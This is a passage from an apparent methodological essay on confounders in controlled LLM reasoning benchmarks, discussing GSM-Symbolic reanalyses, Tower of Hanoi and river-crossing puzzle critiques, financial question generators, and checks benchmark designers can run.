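A generator cannot always set each factor separately. In Web of Lies, one of the ten tasks, the model has to work out who is telling the truth from a chain of claims about other people's honesty. Each extra person adds both a step and a state, so no settings within that task can change one without changing the other.

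### How far domain knowledge can be a setting

Some generators of financial questions are meant to control knowledge as well as reasoning. For *RusFinChain*, Arabov (2026) wrote Russian question templates for 172 financial topics and sorted them into three levels. Basic questions average two steps of simple arithmetic, intermediate ones three steps with operations such as compound interest, and advanced ones about four steps with nested calculations. The formulas get harder as the number of steps increases, so either factor could cause a fall in accuracy between levels. Separating them would require four-step questions with simple percentages and two-step questions with difficult formulas.

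Arabov's templates include Python code that computes the answers, but this helps only if the published answer comes from running the code. In the paper's example, 50,000 rubles earn 7.5% a year, compounded quarterly, for two years. The printed result is 58,123.45 rubles, but the formula beside it gives 58,011.08.

*V-FiLLM* has a setting for financial concepts that is separate from depth. The researcher chooses how often the generator uses a named quantity, such as gross profit, that isn't in the table. The model has to supply the formula, revenue minus the cost of goods sold, then find both figures and subtract. The paper doesn't report accuracy by this setting, so its results don't show how much the named concepts affect accuracy.

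Its results by depth suggest that something besides depth affects accuracy. On the simplified accounts, DeepSeek-v4-Flash scored 77% on one-step questions, 93% on four-step questions and 26% on eight-step questions. The drop at eight steps is expected, but one-step questions should be the easiest. Named concepts might explain the lower score on one-step questions if they were especially common in those questions.

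The most obvious test of knowledge would be to ask for the same number in two ways:

- What was the company's gross profit in 2024?
- What was the company's revenue minus its cost of goods sold in 2024?

Both questions use the same table and arithmetic and have the same answer, but only the first requires the definition. *V-FiLLM* can't make this comparison because its generator is designed to reject the second kind of question, to keep named concepts distinct from ordinary arithmetic.

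Even this pair would not isolate knowledge completely, because the second question also names the two rows to look for and the operation to perform, which makes the search and the planning easier. If a term is unfamiliar, its definition can't be left out without a replacement, because the question would then have no answer. Factual knowledge is easier to control, because a text can supply the facts under invented names, as the *SynthWorlds* articles of Gu, Bhat and colleagues do.

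An invented term would help separate the effect of a familiar name from the effect of being given the formula. A researcher could define "core balance" in the prompt as revenue minus the cost of goods sold and ask the model for the company's core balance. A second prompt could give the same definition for "gross profit", and a third could use "gross profit" without defining it. Comparing accuracy on the first two prompts would show whether a familiar name helps when the model already has the formula. Comparing the last two would show how much the definition helps, including any help in finding the right rows.

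## How controlled datasets bring in confounders of their own

Crossing a generator's settings removes the confounding between them, but each setting can still be confounded with properties it changes as a side effect, such as the size of the numbers in a question or the length of the required answer. Two widely discussed studies led by Apple researchers had this problem.

### New numbers in old word problems

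In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) examined how far high scores on GSM8K reflect reasoning. They turned 100 of its school mathematics problems into templates and used a program to fill in each one 50 times with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the 5,000 variants than on the 100 originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some originals had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

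This comparison assumes that the variants are no harder than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose number ranges close to the original values, but had to widen them somewhat to get enough valid versions. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, noticed that, as a result, the template printed in Mirzadeh and colleagues' paper can't produce the original problem. In that problem, a child has 62 toys, including 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and the rest are bouncy balls. The answer is 14, but the template requires at least 100 toys and at least 85 bouncy balls.

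To estimate how much the larger numbers reduce accuracy, Ivanova and colleagues tested two small models on plain additions. They predicted that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% of the time with ranges closer to the original. The predicted difference for Llama 3 8B was only 0.8 percentage points. These predictions cover only one template.

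Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the full set of originals and variants on 20 open-weight models. For each one, they fitted two logistic regressions with a random intercept, u, for each template:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁ · variant + u

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁ · variant + β₂ · γ + u

Here, variant is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original. The digit load, γ, is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in the question, minus its average. Before the average is subtracted, the original problem about toys has a load of log 62 + log 31 + log 8 + log 9 ≈ 5.1. A version with 250 toys, including 40 blocks, 60 animals and 50 rings, has a load of about 7.5, although the reasoning is the same.

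The numbers in the variants were larger overall than those in the originals. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was 0.12, which means that the share of numbers at or below a given value differed by up to 12 percentage points between the two sets.

In the first regression, 8 of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants. The last two columns show how much the odds of a right answer changed, before and after Długosz and colleagues included digit load:

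| | Originals | Variants | Change in odds | With digit load included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | × 0.23 | × 0.31 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | × 0.33 | × 0.59 |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | × 0.42 | × 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | × 0.43 | × 0.40 |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | × 0.47 | × 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | × 0.49 | × 0.45 |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 31.0% | 22.8% | × 0.50 | × 0.58 |
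| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | × 0.50 | × 0.66 |

Including digit load made the drop non-significant for four of the eight models: Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma 2B, the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B and Mistral. The estimates for the two Gemma models barely changed, though, so losing significance doesn't mean that larger numbers explain the drop. On the log-odds scale, digit load accounts for about half of the drop in Phi-3.5-mini, 40% in Mistral, a fifth in phi-2 and those two Gemma models, and almost none in the other three. Larger numbers are therefore a partial confounder here.

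Only one of the 8 significant drops among the 20 models, the one in phi-2, remains significant after a correction for testing 20 models. Still, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points, and one of the drops that missed significance was 7 points. Each template has only one original question, so the original scores rest on 100 questions however many variants the program makes. A more precise comparison would therefore need more templates, because more variants of the same ones would hardly help.

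For some models, the rerun disagrees sharply with the 2024 results. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that Gemma 7B lost 24 points on the variants and Llama 3 8B gained 14. In the rerun, Gemma 7B lost 0.3 points and Llama 3 8B lost 7.6. Długosz and colleagues mainly suspect that the model versions differed. A copying error seems more likely, because the 2024 results list the same variant scores for these two models as for their instruction-tuned versions (25.6% and 74.6%). The questionable scores also affect the statistical tests of Ivanova and colleagues, who used the published results. They found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B are two of those four.

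### What other prompts revealed

Długosz and colleagues also gave the eight affected models four other prompts. Two reworded the worked examples in the prompt, and two asked for a Python function, which was then run. For five of the models, the drop was not significant with any of these four prompts.

The code prompts made a large difference to phi-2. With the simpler one, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants, compared with 60.0% and 39.7% under the original prompt. The model could evidently set up many of the variants but not calculate the answer. Digit load explained only a fifth of the drop, perhaps because it is a crude measure of arithmetic difficulty that ignores decimals, intermediate results and the type of operation.

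This doesn't rule out memorisation. If phi-2's training data included worked solutions to the originals, the model could have memorised the results of the calculations, which would help only when it had to calculate without a computer. Digit load did not explain the drops for Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, and Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for them other than patterns learned from the training data.

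Changing the prompt can also disrupt a model so much that the comparison is no longer useful. Llama 3 8B scored 55% on the originals with the original prompt but 21% with one of the reworded prompts, where it often gave no answer. The gap between originals and variants was smaller with that reworded prompt, but this is weak evidence that wording caused the gap seen with the original prompt.

The reanalysis covers only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none of the newer ones. It leaves out GPT-4o, which scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the variants in the 2024 study. The strongest models of the time therefore showed little or no drop on the variants.

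### The reply on arithmetic and consistency

In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues responded to Ivanova and colleagues. They checked the calculations in the solutions written by the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and found that 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If errors are independent, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points on problems with four calculations. This is a small part of the 7.9-point drop they reported for this model, but most of the 3.4-point drop in the rerun.

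They also accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, a model that understands a problem should solve every version of it, at least when only the names change. Changing only the names keeps the numbers the same, so digit load can't explain any difference. Models still solved some renamed versions and failed others, although their average scores were much closer to their scores on the originals.

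The evidence for inconsistency is therefore stronger than the evidence for a general drop. But inconsistency may not show a lack of reasoning, since a person who understands a problem can also make a slip. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this but think such slips are very rare on problems this simple.

### Puzzles that need longer answers

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles to test models that reason at length before answering. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the model has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The number of disks sets the difficulty. In all four puzzles, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models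 had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the model had to list every one. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) states that the number of moves in a block-stacking puzzle rises in proportion to the number of blocks. In a puzzle where n red and n blue checkers swap places, the number is (n + 1)² − 1. Adding one to the "size" therefore adds a different number of moves in each puzzle.

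*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that long solutions might not fit in the space allowed. It assumes about 10 tokens per move, after correcting an earlier version that gave the figure as 5. The prompt also told models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution. In the most extreme reading, a model would rewrite the whole list after every move. The table shows what each reading implies, along with the chance of a perfect solution if a model gets each move right 99% of the time:

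| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Tokens if rewritten after every move | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 5,000 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 81,000 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 326,000 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5.2 million | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 84 million | practically 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 336 million | practically 0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models had a limit of about 64,000 tokens, so at this rate they could not write out a 13-disk solution even once. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all towers with more than 12 disks.

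The limit doesn't explain the failures on smaller towers. DeepSeek-R1 solved the 8-disk tower in 18.2% of its attempts, which it couldn't have done if it had rewritten the list after every move. Models also tended to make their first mistake early, at around move 100 of 1,023 with 10 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later tested the same puzzle with 30,000 tokens, and the models never ran out.

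Longer answers can lower accuracy even when there is plenty of room for them, as the last column of the table shows. A model that is equally reliable on every move would seem to collapse between 5 and 10 disks because it has more chances to make a mistake. Accuracy on whole solutions can't distinguish this effect from planning becoming harder for the model.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule this out by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next token. It still failed at 8 disks. This setting removes random choices, but the most likely token can still be wrong. Each number of disks also has only one starting position, so repeated runs should give almost the same answer and are in effect a single attempt. On the 4-block puzzle, R1 succeeded 44% of the time with normal sampling but collapsed at temperature zero, which could easily happen with one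 attempt.

The position of the first mistake is more informative. If a mistake were equally likely on every move, first mistakes would come at about the same point in all the larger towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. This suggests that the extra disks did more than add moves, though with 25 attempts at each size, chance could account for some of the difference.

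### River crossings with no solution

In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that n pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. The original experiments used a three-person boat for larger groups, so the puzzles with six or more pairs were impossible to solve.

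Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles too. They explain that six pairs need a boat for four, which changes the structure of the problem. The larger boat makes the problem much easier, because each actor can always travel with their own agent. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and so on. Six pairs then need only 9 crossings, while three pairs in a boat for two need 11. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless the boat stays the same size. Even in the corrected data, the boat grows from two seats to three when the number of pairs goes from three to four.

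Neither objection applies to the failure with three pairs. This puzzle has an 11-move solution, which takes little space to write out, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed it and could make its first mistake as early as move 4. The same model solved the 31-move tower almost every time. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large river-crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, so the models had probably seen fewer of them in training. They therefore advise against comparing difficulty across puzzles.

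The claim that models can't follow a given procedure is harder to judge. Accuracy did not improve when the prompt included an algorithm for the tower and checker puzzles. The tower algorithm spells out what to do, but the checker algorithm consists only of trying each possible move and backing up from dead ends, so the model still has to search for a solution. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the tower, whose algorithm is so well known that the models may not have needed it in the prompt.

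These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the sizes at which they failed do not show where current models would fail. The design problems would still affect a test of any model.

### Edits that imply more than they state

Measuring properties such as number size or answer length won't catch every unintended change, because some changes happen in how the model interprets the prompt. Suppose a researcher asks a model to play a shopper and say whether it would buy a bottle of water, changing only the price from $1 to $5. At $5, the model may imagine an airport shop or an expensive brand, and so a shopper who expects to pay more. If so, comparing its answers wouldn't show how a price rise affects sales in the same shop.

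The researcher could describe the shop, the brand and the usual price in both prompts. That keeps more of the background fixed, but it narrows the question, and mentioning the usual price may draw attention to the increase.

Language can carry hidden information in the same way. If a researcher asks about Egyptian customs in Arabic and American customs in English, culture and language vary together. Asking about both countries in both languages would separate culture from language. Even then, a question about Egypt in English might suggest that the asker is a foreigner, and so call for a different answer.

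Tables have similar problems. Raising a company's revenue from thousands of dollars to billions to study number size also changes the company from a corner shop to a multinational, and the model may apply different accounting conventions. Lengthening a table from 5 rows to 200 may make it look like a database export instead of a summary.

Another part of *GSM-Symbolic* depends heavily on what a prompt implies. Mirzadeh and colleagues added to each problem a statement that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of the kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Many models subtracted those five. GPT-4o scored 94.9% on the ordinary variants and 63.1% with the added statements, and o1-preview fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. These drops are much larger than those from changing names and numbers, and Ivanova and colleagues found them significant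 for every model.

The added statement makes the problem longer and introduces another number. A reader may also assume that the statement matters, because school problems rarely include irrelevant details. Some of the wording strengthens that impression. One problem asks how much more 10 loaves of bread cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader could take the "if" to mean that the donation affects the answer.

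Mirzadeh and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They gave models eight worked examples in which the right solution ignores a similar statement, which should have made the convention clear. Llama 3 8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. But these small models may not have learned much from the examples. Ivanova and colleagues suggest telling the model that some of the information may be irrelevant. It would also help to test statements without a number, such as "some of them were a bit smaller than average". If those did much less harm, the extra number would be a more likely cause than the irrelevance.

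### Whether the results carry over to real tasks

A synthetic dataset can isolate a factor and still measure an effect that doesn't occur in real documents. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles cover a narrow range of reasoning and that a program can check every step, which is rarely possible elsewhere. In the generated tables of *TabularMath*, all the numbers a question needs are in one clearly labelled row, whereas a real financial question may require figures from several rows and a footnote.

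Scores, rankings and effects may not transfer equally well from controlled datasets to real data, and scores are the least likely to transfer. In *V-FiLLM*, models on average scored much higher on simplified accounts than on real reports, but the best model scored nearly the same on both. A high score on the simplified accounts therefore overestimated some models much more than others.

Rankings can transfer well when the synthetic items closely resemble the real ones. Across the 20 models that Długosz and colleagues tested, scores on the originals and the variants have a rank correlation of 0.97. Only phi-2 moved by more than three places, from ninth to thirteenth. This is a fairly easy test, because the variants copy the originals and the models' scores range from 10% to 91%. A ranking of models with similar scores would be less stable. Performance also does not always transfer between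 different tasks. In the puzzle experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a long tower but not a short river crossing.

Researchers who want to isolate a factor mostly need its effect to transfer to real data. There is some encouraging evidence that the effect of table size does. Extra rows hurt models that read the table but hardly affected those that wrote code, both with the real tables in *RADAR* and with the generated ones in *TabularMath*. Because the two benchmarks use different questions and models, their agreement supports the direction of the effect and its dependence on code, but not its exact size.

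### Checks a designer can run

The first check is to compare the new items with the originals on every property that might affect accuracy, such as number size, question length and the length of the required answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the number of digits in the answers but judged the increase too small to matter. It would be safer to draw each new number with as many digits as the one it replaces. The designer should also confirm that every template can reproduce its original problem.

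When two properties necessarily change together, changing the task may separate them. For the Tower of Hanoi, a researcher could give models a position partway through the solution and ask for only the next 31 moves. The answer would then be the same length with 8, 10 or 12 disks, so answer length could not explain any fall in accuracy. Asking for 31, 63 and 127 moves with the same 10-disk tower would show the effect of answer length.

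A program can check that a small puzzle has a solution by searching all the possible moves. For word problems, a program can compute the answer but can't tell whether the wording is clear. Mirzadeh and colleagues read ten versions of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. This could still miss an ambiguous question if two models happened to give the intended answer, so it would help to have people solve a sample without seeing the answers.

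The designer can check what a prompt implies by asking the model about it in a separate run. In the water example, the designer could ask the model to describe the shop at each price. If the descriptions differ, the prompt needs to specify the background.

The last check is to make the same change to real items. A researcher who has studied table size with a generator could add the same number of irrelevant rows to a few hundred real tables, without changing the questions or answers. If 20 extra rows lower scores by 10 points on generated tables and 2 points on real ones, something about the generated tables makes extra rows more harmful. For example, the added rows may look too much like the row the model needs, which the researcher can test by making them less similar.
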